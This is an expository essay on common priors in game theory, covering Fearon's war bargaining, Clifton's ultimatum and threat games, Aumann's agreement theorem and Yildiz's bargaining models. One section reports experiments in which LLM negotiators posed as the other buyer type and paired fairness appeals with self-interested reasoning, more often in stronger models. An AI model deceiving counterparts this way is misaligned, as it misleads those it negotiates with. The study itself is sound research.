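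B accepts a demand of 60 whether its costs are high or low, but accepts a demand of 90 only if they are high. If A's credence in high costs is $q$, demanding 90 has an expected value of $90q+30(1-q)$, which is more than 60 when $q$ is above one half. A then demands 90, and if B's costs are low the two go to war, although both would have done better with a split of 55 to 45.

A should ignore what B says about its own costs. If A demanded less from a state that claimed to have low costs, B would make that claim whatever its costs were. Fearon proves that if announcements don't themselves affect payoffs and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces.

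Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was true, but Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing. The German chancellor was hiding how strongly Germany backed Austria and did not want to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and did not learn its intentions.

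*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, the evidence left after both sides have bargained may be little help in predicting which disputes will end in war.

### The ultimatum game

Clifton uses an example based on the ultimatum game to show how much can depend on the prior. A proposer offers a responder a share $s$ of a pot worth 1. If she accepts, they divide the pot that way, and if she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about the money from this offer would accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers. A responder who rejects one may dislike being treated unfairly, be committed to refusing unfair deals, or expect a refusal to bring better offers later, from this proposer or from someone looking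 on.

In Clifton's model, the responder considers any offer below 0.4 unfair. Accepting an unfair offer is worth $s-F$ to her, where $F$ is how much she dislikes unfairness. Rejecting it is worth $I$, which is what she expects to gain in future. She therefore accepts an unfair offer only if

$$s>F+I.$$

Suppose the proposer has watched her play many times, and she has always accepted offers above 0.2 and rejected offers below it. He infers that $F+I=0.2$. He considers two possibilities, that $F$ is 0.15 and $I$ is 0.05, or that $F$ is 0.05 and $I$ is 0.15. As with the dealer's two costs, both fit the record equally well, so his credences stay at his prior.

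Now the two of them play once, and both know that there will be no later round. $I$ drops out, and she accepts any offer above $F$. Let $q$ be the proposer's credence that $F$ is 0.05. Only two offers are worth considering:

| Offer | If $F$ is 0.15 | If $F$ is 0.05 | Proposer's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.15 | She accepts | She accepts | about 0.85 |
| Just above 0.05 | She rejects | She accepts | about $0.95q$ |

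The low offer is better for him when $q$ is above 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. With a prior of 0.5, he expects 0.475 from the low offer, so he makes the higher one. With a prior of 0.9, he expects 0.855 and makes the low offer. If $F$ is really 0.15, she rejects it and both get nothing. Watching her play another million of the earlier games would not have prevented this.

Clifton admits choosing a prior that produces a bad outcome. A proposer with a credence of 0.9 that the responder has the lower $F$ expects a rejection one time in ten. If nine in ten such responders did have the lower $F$, the lower offer would be the right choice, though it would gain him only 0.005 on average. With a credence of 0.89, he would make the higher offer.

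The proposer could try to separate $F$ from $I$ by watching her in different situations, especially in single games with strangers, where only $F$ should matter. This works if she doesn't know he is watching. If she does, she knows that her choices in those games can affect later offers. Suppose her $F$ is 0.05 and a stranger offers her 0.10. She loses 0.05 by rejecting it. But if the rejection convinces the next proposer that her $F$ is 0.15, he will offer 0.15 instead of 0.05, and she gains 0.10. So she rejects the stranger's offer, just as a responder with an $F$ of 0.15 would. Watching her in different situations reveals her type only if she expects nobody to use the result, or if she would lose more by pretending than she could gain later.

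### Language models that hide their type

The experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* give some idea of how often language models pretend. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated against copies of themselves over a quantity of goods and a payment. The buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the seller's instructions gave each case equal probability. A high-demand buyer has a reason to pose as a low-demand one, because a seller who knows there is more profit to share will ask for more of it.

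Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the buyer's public message and private reasoning at each turn and labelled the turn as an honest signal, an imitation of the other type, plain profit-seeking or something else. On average across negotiations, high-demand buyers imitated the other type in 13.8% of their turns, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers. High-demand buyers signalled honestly in 21.9% of their turns, compared with 64.7% for low-demand buyers. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they depend on one model's interpretation of 6,279 turns, and the paper calls the imitation rate approximate.

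When these buyers made the first offer, high-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6. This was far from pooling, and a seller could probably have guessed the type in most cases. In theory, a high-demand buyer should imitate a low-demand buyer more when she is impatient and the seller is patient, because imitation helps her most then. But imitation was least common in that case, at 9.2% of turns, and most common when both sides were patient, at 17.8%.

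More capable models pretended more often. Averaged over both types of buyer, the rate was 4.5% in the weakest group of models, 6.9% in the middle group and 11.1% in the strongest. The strongest group consisted of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Newer models have since overtaken these, so current models may well pretend more often still.

The researchers also used a language model to compare what buyers and sellers said with their private reasoning. It classified 56.5% of turns as combining an appeal to fairness with purely self-interested reasoning. The researchers treat this figure as exploratory. If it is even roughly right, a model's complaint that an offer is unfair is weak evidence that the model has a high $F$ in Clifton's game.

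### When types come out anyway

Under Spence's condition, an observer can trust a signal of some quality if a sender who lacks that quality would not find it worth sending. In a crisis, a government can signal its determination by mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Fearon notes that actions which create a real risk of war meet the condition easily, because a determined government fears war less than a bluffing one does. Each side can therefore learn how determined the other is, but the signals they learn from can raise the risk of war.

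An observer is better off when several agents hold the same secret. In *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (1991), Ramey and Kyle Bagwell extended the model of the price-cutting monopolist to several firms that all know their industry's costs. The firms can't coordinate a deception, and in one equilibrium their undistorted prices reveal the costs. Roughly, a firm gains little by distorting its own price if the others' prices reveal the costs anyway.

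Hard evidence can reveal even types that would prefer to stay hidden. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth 60, 80 or 100 to a buyer, and the seller has an inspection report that shows which. If no seller showed the report, a buyer would pay up to 80, the average value, so a seller whose machine is worth 100 will show it. The machines whose reports are not shown are then worth 70 on average, so a seller whose machine is worth 80 will show the report too. A buyer can then infer that a seller who doesn't show the report has a machine worth 60.

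This works only if the buyer knows that the seller has a report, the report is hard to forge, and the seller can easily show it. None of these conditions held before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. Their estimates differed largely because Japan knew much more about both armies. According to Fearon, the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its forces were, and states rarely publicise their war plans because an enemy who knows them may fight better. Resolve is even harder to document, although AI systems might one day be able to prove something about their resolve by showing each other their code.

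A buyer can also choose rules under which the seller does best by telling the truth. Suppose she asks the seller for his lowest price and then draws a price at random between 0 and 100. If the drawn price is at least what he stated, he sells at the drawn price, and otherwise there is no sale. He can't gain by lying, because overstating could lose him a sale he wanted and understating could force him to sell for less than his true lowest price.

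Getting a truthful answer from the seller costs the buyer money, though. If the machine is worth 100 to her, she gains 18 on average from a seller whose lowest price is 40 and 4.5 from one whose lowest price is 70. With a credence of 0.6 in the low type, her expected gain is 12.6, compared with 36 from offering 40. She must also be able to commit to the rules, since otherwise she could hear the seller's answer and then offer exactly that amount.

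The seller also will not be honest if his answer can hurt him later. Suppose the buyer plans to make an offer for a second, identical machine next month. A low-type seller who states 70 instead of 40 loses 4.5 on average this month, but he can expect next month's offer to be 70 instead of 40, a gain of 30.

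## Whether reasonable agents may have different priors

Two buyers can watch the same seller, update without error and still disagree about his type, because they started from different priors. If reason allowed only one prior, at least one of them would have made a mistake. Harsanyi thought it did. According to Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, Harsanyi held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. The argument from there to a common prior is short:

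1. Rational agents with the same evidence have the same credences.
2. So if two rational agents have different credences, they have different evidence.
3. Rational agents update by Bayes' rule. If we take away everything that each has learned and the other hasn't, both are left with the same evidence, and so with the same credences. Those credences are their common prior.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which Savage's axioms don't support. They require each person's preferences to be consistent with each other, but not with anyone else's. Two buyers with priors of 0.6 and 0.9 can both satisfy the axioms.

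Harsanyi therefore looked for further principles that would single out one prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, mentions simplicity and the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to distinguish. With two types of seller, indifference gives the low type a probability of 1/2. But if the buyer splits the low type into sellers who are nearly bankrupt and sellers who are about to retire, there are three possibilities, and the low type's probability becomes 2/3.

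Hédoin adds a problem specific to beliefs about other people. Suppose Ann has a list of principles for choosing priors. What Bob will do depends on his own prior, so the principles give her the right probabilities for his actions only if he uses them too. She therefore also needs a credence about whether he does. This affects her prior over his beliefs and plans, but not her prior over his costs, which don't depend on the principles he uses.

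Most other defences of the common prior are pragmatic. One is the worry that economists could explain anything if they could choose any prior for each agent. Hédoin, following Morris, replies that the same worry applies to preferences. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also disputes that "anything can happen" if the assumption is dropped.

### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they rest on completely different evidence.

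One of Aumann's examples can be adapted to sellers. Ann and Bob are about to meet one of four sellers, each equally likely. Sellers 1 and 4 are low types, and sellers 2 and 3 are high types. A broker tells Ann whether the seller is one of the first two or one of the last two, and tells Bob only whether it is seller 4. Both know that the broker does this. The seller they are about to meet is seller 1. Ann learns that it is seller 1 or 2, so her credence in a low type is 1/2. Bob learns that it isn't seller 4, so his credence is 1/3.

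Each can work out the other's credence, but Bob's is not common knowledge. As far as Bob knows, the seller could be number 3. If so, Ann would think it might be number 4, in which case Bob's credence would be 1. So Bob isn't sure that Ann knows his credence.

Now suppose Bob announces his 1/3. If the seller were number 3, Ann would realise that it wasn't number 4, and her credence in a low type would drop to zero. Instead she announces 1/2. Her credence hasn't changed, but her announcement now lets Bob rule out seller 3, so he moves to 1/2 as well.

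The proof is just as simple. Let $P$ be the smallest event that is common knowledge. The different things Ann might have learned divide $P$ into parts. Her credence in the event $A$ is common knowledge, so it has the same value, $q_{\text{Ann}}$, in every part. The average over the parts is therefore also $q_{\text{Ann}}$, and the same reasoning applies to Bob:

$$q_{\text{Ann}}=p(A\mid P)=q_{\text{Bob}}.$$

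If they had different priors, the middle term would be a different number for each of them, and the argument would fail.

Aumann recognised that one could use the theorem against Harsanyi. People who respect each other's opinions often disagree openly, which seems to show that they don't share a prior. But Aumann didn't think this was conclusive, since each may suspect the other of some systematic bias. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the proof also requires Ann and Bob to have common knowledge of which prior they share and that both update by Bayes' rule. If they share a prior but Bob thinks Ann might have a different one, they can have common knowledge that they disagree. So open disagreement, even between perfectly rational agents, doesn't prove that their priors differ.

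Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, defines a distance between ordinary priors and shows that if it is small, commonly known posteriors must be close too. Bach and Perea, in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, consider agents that also have backup priors, which they use when something happens that their first prior ruled out. The chain store's competitors, for example, would need a backup prior if the store fought when they were certain that it wouldn't. Bach and Perea find that a slight difference in a backup prior, however far down the list, can lead to completely opposed posteriors.

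### Whether there was an earlier stage

In Harsanyi's model, players don't know even their own types until the lottery assigns them. But a real seller may never have been ignorant of his own preferences. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that this leaves the common prior without a clear meaning. If there was an earlier stage, the players had priors then, but not necessarily the same ones. If there wasn't, the players have only their present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the "prior" is just part of the notation that describes them. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, likewise argue that common knowledge of a model doesn't imply that the players have a prior over its states.

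Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as the situations that axioms describe often are. He proved that if players with the same information always have the same probabilities, and update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin calls this circular because the first condition restates the common prior assumption. That seems right, since the proof shows what Harsanyi's first premise implies but gives no reason to believe it.

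Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, have a better answer to Gul, which doesn't need an earlier stage. They use an example of Gul's about whether it is raining, which we can turn into one about a seller. The seller knows his own type. The buyer's credence in the low type is either 0.4 or 0.5, and the seller thinks these equally likely, whichever type he is. All of this is common knowledge. Now consider a contract with these payments:

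| Seller's type | Buyer's credence in the low type | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.4 | 0 |
| low | 0.5 | 22 |
| high | 0.4 | 20 |
| high | 0.5 | 2 |

Both types of seller expect the contract to pay 11, the average of 0 and 22 or of 20 and 2. The buyer expects it to pay 12 in either case, since 0.6 × 20 = 12 and 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 = 12. If she buys the contract from him for 11.5, both expect to gain and both know this, so no common prior fits their beliefs.

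Bonanno and Nehring take the assumption that two people have a common prior to mean, roughly, that there is nothing of this kind on which they agree to disagree. This is a claim about their present beliefs, so Gul's objection doesn't make it meaningless. But the definition doesn't explain why rational agents should satisfy it.

### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers have debated Harsanyi's first premise directly. Roger White defended it in 2005 as uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence never permits more than one rational attitude to a proposition. Permissivists hold that it sometimes permits more than one.

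Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that everyone on one side is irrational. A defender of uniqueness can reply that no two people have exactly the same evidence. Schoenfield answers that the relevant evidence is in books and papers that all the palaeontologists can read. If small differences in their private lives also counted, so might knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, and we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher does.

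Schoenfield's other argument is that if uniqueness is true, there is an exact number of black ravens that one must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black, and it is hard to see what could determine that number. Rudolf Carnap tried and failed to find principles that would yield exact credences. Thomas Kelly, another permissivist, remarked in 2014 that uniqueness is most plausible when the only options are to believe something, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. A prior over a seller's type has to be much more precise than a choice among those three options.

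Permissivists can accept that some cases allow only one reasonable prior. A buyer who knows that the seller was drawn at random from a register with 60% low types can't reasonably start with a 0.9 probability that the seller is a low type. The case for permissivism is stronger when the seller is a stranger from an unfamiliar trade.

White's main objection is that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. If the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, weighing it carefully seems no better than taking a pill that produces one or the other at random. Schoenfield replies that a rational person forms beliefs by her own standards (for a Bayesian, her prior), which she expects to lead her to the truth.

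A calculation shows how this works. Count the low type as 1 and the high type as 0, and measure the error of a credence by its squared distance from the truth. A buyer whose credence is 0.6 expects an average error of

$$0.6\times(1-0.6)^2+0.4\times 0.6^2=0.24$$

from her own credence, and 0.33 from a credence of 0.9. A buyer whose credence is 0.9 expects an error of 0.09 from her own credence and 0.18 from 0.6. Neither has any reason to take a pill that might give her the other's credence.

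But every credence passes this test, since each minimises the error its own holder expects. According to Ye (2019), defenders of uniqueness reply that appealing to standards only moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. Schoenfield's answer explains why a buyer with a credence of 0.6 shouldn't switch to 0.9, but it doesn't explain why she should have started at 0.6, and on a permissivist view there may be no reason why she should have.

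### Where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors without assuming uniqueness. Hanson asks what an agent should think about how she came to have her prior. Each agent $i$ has a hypothetical "pre-prior" $q_i$, which covers both ordinary events and the priors that everyone might have ended up with. The pre-priors may differ from agent to agent. But Hanson requires each agent's prior to be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the fact that the agents have the priors they do:

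$$q_i(E\mid p_1,\dots,p_N)=p_i(E).$$

Suppose a coin toss decided which of two buyers would have a prior of 0.6 that the seller is the low type and which would have a prior of 0.9. The first buyer got 0.6. Under Hanson's condition, her pre-prior must give the low type a probability of 0.6 conditional on the actual result of the toss and 0.9 conditional on the other result. She must therefore think the toss was evidence about the seller. If she thinks it was unrelated to him, the two conditional probabilities must be equal, and so must the two buyers' priors.

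More generally, an agent who meets the condition must believe that her prior would have been different only in situations where the chances were different too. She must also believe that, given her own prior, other agents' priors carry no further information. Hanson thinks we can seldom believe this about ourselves. If optimism is partly genetic, a sister and brother get their optimism by the same random process, and neither is more likely to inherit it when optimism is justified.

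Schoenfield concludes nearly the opposite. If the evidence permitted a belief, discovering that it came from one's upbringing is no reason to give it up. A buyer could add that nobody ever held her pre-prior, and that she has only her actual prior for judging where that prior came from. Still, Hanson's condition explains why it is uncomfortable for a buyer to learn that a coin toss gave her a credence of 0.6 instead of 0.9.

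Even if Hanson is right, his argument implies only that two buyers who agree about the coin should have the same prior. That prior could be 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9.

We can extend Hanson's argument to neural networks, though he does not discuss them. A trained network's beliefs about sellers may depend on its training data, its design and its random seed, which is the number that fixes its initial weights and the order of its training examples.

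- **Data.** Two networks that saw different sellers have different evidence. Hanson would count this as a difference in information, not in priors, so it is harmless if each network treats its data as evidence.
- **Design.** A developer may have chosen a design because it predicted sellers better in tests. The network's prior would then track the truth to some extent, and it might reasonably trust its own prior over a rival's. If the developer instead chose a training method that makes the network suspicious because suspicious buyers get better prices, the prior has an origin that has nothing to do with whether sellers are honest.
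- **Seed.** This is the coin toss again. If two networks differ only in their seeds, and one starts at 0.6 and the other at 0.9, neither can think that its seed was better informed about sellers.

A developer could reduce the effect of the seed by training many copies and averaging their credences. Two developers who did this with the same data and design would get nearly the same average. Developers with different designs might get noticeably different averages, and each could have a reasonable basis for preferring its own design.

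### When evidence removes the disagreement

Differences between priors matter less if evidence eventually outweighs them. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two agents who make the same observations can both be certain that their forecasts of everything still to be observed will become arbitrarily close, provided the agents agree about what is possible. Agreeing in this sense means that each gives positive probability to every event to which the other does, including events that concern an infinite series of observations. Kalai and Lehrer's result about repeated games rests on a similar condition.

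Suppose two buyers meet a long series of sellers from one population and find out each seller's type afterwards. The first buyer starts as if she had already seen six low types among ten sellers, and the second as if she had seen nine. Their first forecasts are 0.6 and 0.9. After 100 sellers, of whom 60 are low types, the forecasts are

$$\frac{6+60}{10+100}=0.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{9+60}{10+100}\approx 0.63.$$

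After 1,000 sellers with the same share of low types, the first two buyers' estimates of the rate are 0.600 and 0.603. The theorem doesn't cover a third buyer who is certain that the rate is 0.9, because she rules out rates that the first buyer considers possible.

The theorem covers only agents' forecasts of what they will observe, so they can still disagree about what explains their observations. For example, they may disagree about how a dealer's total cost divides into parts, because his sales can't reveal the division. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the forecasts take to converge. Two governments in a crisis, or two AI systems in their first negotiation, may have to act long before that happens.

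### Limited agents with the same evidence

Agents with limited computation can also disagree because they simplify the same evidence differently. Suppose two buyers study the same register of 1,000 sellers. One sorts the sellers by size and finds that 80% of small firms were low types. The other sorts them by region and finds that 40% of northern firms were. The present seller is a small northern firm, and the register contains only three others. The first buyer's credence that the seller is a low type is 0.8 and the second's is 0.4, although both counted correctly. If they sorted by every recorded fact, almost every seller would be in a group of his own, so they have to use fewer facts, and the evidence doesn't determine which ones.

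Reasonable agents may also mean different things by the same words. In *Ambiguous Language and Consensus* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets showed that people with a common prior can agree to disagree if their language is ambiguous. Suppose two buyers both think there is a 30% chance that the seller needs to sell within a week and a 70% chance that the seller needs to sell within a month. If "urgent" means within a week to one buyer and within a month to the other, the first will put the chance of an urgent sale at 30% and the second at 70%, even though they agree about when the seller is likely to need to sell. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that a full common prior would also cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous sentence, but a limited agent may never have noticed that a word has a second meaning.

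In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Hanson considered agents who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the calculations, so each agent's estimate is the correct Bayesian estimate plus some error. Hanson showed that if two such agents meet certain simple consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree about the average size of someone's errors. Private information about the world doesn't affect that average. If one buyer says 0.6, the other says 0.9, and neither will change their estimate, the dispute is ultimately about which of them calculates badly.

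Perhaps people with a common prior fail to agree only because agreeing would take too long. Aaronson expected this to be true and found that it mostly wasn't. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their credences. They will come within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of messages of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2},$$

however much each of them knows. To come within 0.1 with probability 0.9 takes on the order of a thousand messages, and two bits per message are enough. Roughly, this is because each announcement raises the average square of the announced credence by the average squared gap between it and the one before. While the two still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability $\delta$, the rise is at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The average square can never exceed 1, so large gaps can't continue for long.

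These conversations are very unlike human ones. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice gives them 90%. Before Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect his to rise, on average, to 90% once he hears it.

Computing the messages is much harder than sending them. Aaronson gives a procedure by which limited agents can imitate perfect Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference. The agents estimate their credences by random sampling and add noise to their messages to hide small errors. The running time doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. When $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1, that expression equals a billion, and no computer could carry out a number of steps exponential in a billion. Aaronson calls the procedure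 impractical but expects improvements. He concludes that the more basic question is where differences between priors come from.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior. A human and an AI system exchange messages until their expectations about some shared objective are close, each calculated from its own prior. If the task has $D$ possible states, the number of messages is at most of the order of

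$$D+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The second term resembles Aaronson's bound, but the first is new and can be enormous, since thirty yes-or-no facts make $D$ more than a billion. With $N$ agents and $M$ tasks, the bound becomes $MN^2D+M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. For agents with limited computation and noisy messages, Nayebi finds a further exponential slowdown.

Aaronson and Nayebi both assume that agents report honestly, but a seller with a reason to hide his type won't. Messages in Nayebi's model also rule out states, so they can change a credence only if someone has private evidence to reveal. Lipman's two people, who disagreed about the value of an asset, had no private evidence. They could exchange credences forever without getting any closer to agreement, so the bound can't apply to them.

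## What happens when agents act on different priors, and what can be done

If agents can't resolve a difference between their priors by talking, they have to act on different priors. Developers could reasonably give their agents different priors over private information, and some combinations lead to disaster. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem and gives a threat as an example.

One agent, the threatener, announces that it will do serious damage unless another agent, the target, hands over some resources. Some threateners can commit to carrying out the threat, while others can only bluff. Suppose the target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. If the target's credence that the threatener is committed is $p$, its expected loss from refusing is $10p$, so it gives in only if $p$ is above 0.2.

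An executed threat is the worst outcome for both sides, so a threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the target to give in. Suppose it assumes that the target's credence is 0.3, but the target's credence is really 0.1. The threatener commits itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. In general, this happens when

$$\text{target's credence}\;<\;\frac{\text{cost of giving in}}{\text{cost of an executed threat}}\;<\;\text{credence the threatener expects}.$$

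The size of the mismatch matters less than whether the two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which the target gives in. If the threatener expects 0.9 and the target holds 0.25, the target gives in and nobody carries out a threat. If the threatener expects 0.21 and the target holds 0.19, the target refuses and the result is as bad as before.

(The example assumes that agents that can't commit make the same threats as a bluff. Otherwise hearing a threat would prove that it was genuine, and the target would give in whatever its prior.)

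### What goes wrong in the example

Clifton defines the 0.3 as the credence that the threatener, which knows whether it is committed, thinks the target has in that commitment. With a common prior, the threatener could always work out the target's credence correctly. But a common prior isn't necessary. If the threatener simply knew that the target's credence was 0.1, it would expect a refusal and make no threat, however strange it found the target's prior. The harm therefore comes from a false belief about the other agent's prior. Clifton recognises this in a footnote and suggests that many misperceptions in international relations might be modelled in the same way.

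Clifton's claim that agents with a common prior would always avoid executed threats holds in this game only because the target has no private information. Suppose both sides agree on 0.3, and both know that nine targets in ten would lose 10 from an executed threat while the tenth would lose only 3. The tenth target loses 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average by refusing, so it refuses. If the threatener gains 2 when a target gives in and loses 8 when it carries out a threat, its expected gain from threatening is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. It therefore makes the threat and has to carry it out one time in ten, although neither side has a false belief about the other's prior. Fearon's states can go to war for the same reason.

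### When both sides know that they disagree

Knowing the other side's prior protects the threatener because its result depends only on what the target does. Sometimes the result depends on something else that the two sides disagree about. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, reviews the standard example, a lawsuit. A plaintiff claims 100 and thinks she has a 0.7 chance of winning. The defendant puts her chance at 0.4. A trial would cost each of them 10, and each knows exactly what the other thinks. The plaintiff expects to come away with 70 − 10 = 60, so she won't settle for less. The defendant expects to lose 40 + 10 = 50, so he won't pay more. They go to court and waste 20 between them. With credences $p_1$ and $p_2$, costs $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a claim of $J$, no settlement satisfies both if

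$$p_1-p_2>\frac{c_1+c_2}{J}.$$

Open disagreement can be costly, and many economists have used it to explain strikes and other delays in bargaining. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz showed that such disagreement doesn't always cause delay. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a dollar that loses 30% of its value every round, and one of them is chosen at random each round to make an offer. In every round, Ann is certain that she will make all the remaining offers, Bob is certain that he will, and each knows what the other believes.

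If there are only two rounds, they can't agree in the first. Whoever makes the last offer can take everything, so each expects to get the whole dollar in the second round, when it will be worth 0.70. Satisfying both would take 1.40. But suppose there are four rounds:

- In round 4, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
- In round 3, each expects to take everything in the next round, so they don't agree.
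- In round 2, each knows that failing to agree now means waiting until round 4, when the dollar will be worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its present value. Whoever makes the offer therefore gives the other 0.49 and keeps 0.51.
- In round 1, each expects to keep 0.51 in the next round, which is worth 0.7 × 0.51 ≈ 0.36 now. Together they want about 0.71, so they agree at once.

Both are as overconfident as they could be, but their overconfidence leaves so little to gain in round 2 that waiting isn't worthwhile. Yildiz proves that the two sides agree immediately whenever both know they will stay optimistic for long enough. This result is about optimism over future offers, so it doesn't cover the lawsuit, in which each side expects to do well without any agreement. It also requires each side to know the other's beliefs. Otherwise, each would gain by seeming more optimistic than it was, which Yildiz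 expects would cause delays.

Long delays return if the two sides can learn. In the model in *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004), Ann and Bob update their beliefs as they see who gets to make each offer. Suppose Ann starts as if she had made three of five earlier offers, and Bob starts as if she had made only one of the five. She puts her chance of making any given later offer at 0.6, and he puts his at 0.8. Each expects the other to be persuaded by seeing who makes the offers, so each would rather wait.

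If waiting costs 1% of the dollar per round, working backwards through Yildiz's equations shows that Ann and Bob settle in the eighth round, after wasting about 7% of the dollar. Both could have calculated this date at the start. But before the first offer, Ann expects to end up with about 0.48 and Bob with about 0.65, which add up to more than the dollar, so no split can give both what they expect. They settle in the eighth round because beliefs change more slowly as evidence accumulates, and by then neither expects to persuade the other soon enough to make waiting worthwhile. They still disagree at that point, since the chances they give themselves add up to 1.17. The delay can be arbitrarily long if both are patient enough.

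### Agreements that depend on disagreement

Ann and Bob could avoid the delay by betting on who gets to make the later offers. In the first round, they could sign a contract that gives a larger share to whoever turns out to be right. Yıldız shows in *Bargaining over Risky Assets* that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if the two sides can reach every allocation that can't be improved for one without hurting the other. When priors differ, such allocations generally include bets.

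Both of them want the bet, but that may not make it a good outcome. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Half hope the bridge will end the country's old way of life and believe it will. The other half want to keep the old way of life and believe the bridge will hardly affect it. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge. It isn't a reason to leave the bridge unbuilt either.

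Any two people with different priors and opposed tastes can agree in this way. Suppose Ann wants outcome $c$ and thinks event $E$ is 80% likely, while Bob wants outcome $c'$ and thinks $E$ is 20% likely. Both would like a deal that produces $c$ if $E$ happens and $c'$ otherwise, because each expects an 80% chance of getting what they want, even though the deal is certain to disappoint one of them. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

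Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates such cases from ordinary trade. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single shared belief could justify all their preferences. Going to court fails the test because, under any shared belief about the chance of winning, the two sides together would expect to lose 20 by going to trial, so no such belief could make both prefer it to every settlement. If a seller values the machine at 40 and a buyer values it at 100, a sale at 55 passes because it doesn't depend on different beliefs.

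Two agents with different priors can both be satisfied with a bet that only moves money between their owners, or with a fight that destroys some of it. Anyone who judges automated negotiators by whether both sides were satisfied with the deal when they made it would count both outcomes as successes.

### Agreeing on a prior in advance

The most direct remedy for the prior selection problem is for developers to coordinate before they deploy their agents. They could build a single agent together, or they could agree on the complete learning algorithms of separate agents, which would fix how each agent forms its credences. Clifton thinks such full coordination may be unrealistic and suggests that developers agree only on a procedure for setting a common prior in high-stakes encounters.

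In the threat example, any shared figure prevents threats from being carried out. If the figure is below 0.2, no one makes threats. If it is above 0.2, the target pays 2 every time a threatener asks. A developer who expects its agents to receive threats will therefore want a low figure, while one who expects its agents to make them will want a high one. The developers have to bargain over the prior, even though both would accept either figure to avoid executed threats.

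The agent also needn't believe the agreed probability. A target that privately believes the probability is 0.1 but has agreed to act on 0.3 must pay 2 to avoid what it expects to be an average loss of only 1. Its developer has to make it keep the agreement anyway, and the threatener has to be confident that the target will do so. Clifton's proposal is therefore less strange than it first sounds. In effect, the developers agree on how their agents will act, and they can do that without changing their minds about the evidence.

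The rule can't just be a number in a prompt, because a language model may not act on that number and its own probabilities can change with the wording of a question. Outside guidance can still help. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites 2026 experiments by Chen and Huang in which language models played suppliers bargaining with human retailers and needed guidance about their reservation profit to behave stably.

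### Fitting a prior to shared data

Developers who can't agree on a prior might still agree on a way to measure how well a credence fits the evidence. Clifton suggests a loss function $L$, which gives a worse score to credences that fit worse. The agents then adopt whichever credence has the best score on the data $H_t$ that both have seen by time $t$:

$$p(H_t)=\arg\min_p L(p,H_t).$$

Suppose both agents have a record of 20 earlier threats by similar agents. The targets refused every time, and the threateners carried out five of the threats. The most common loss function penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The single credence that minimises this loss over the record is 5/20 = 0.25. If the agents would otherwise have used 0.1 and 0.3, they now both use 0.25, and neither has to trust the other's report.

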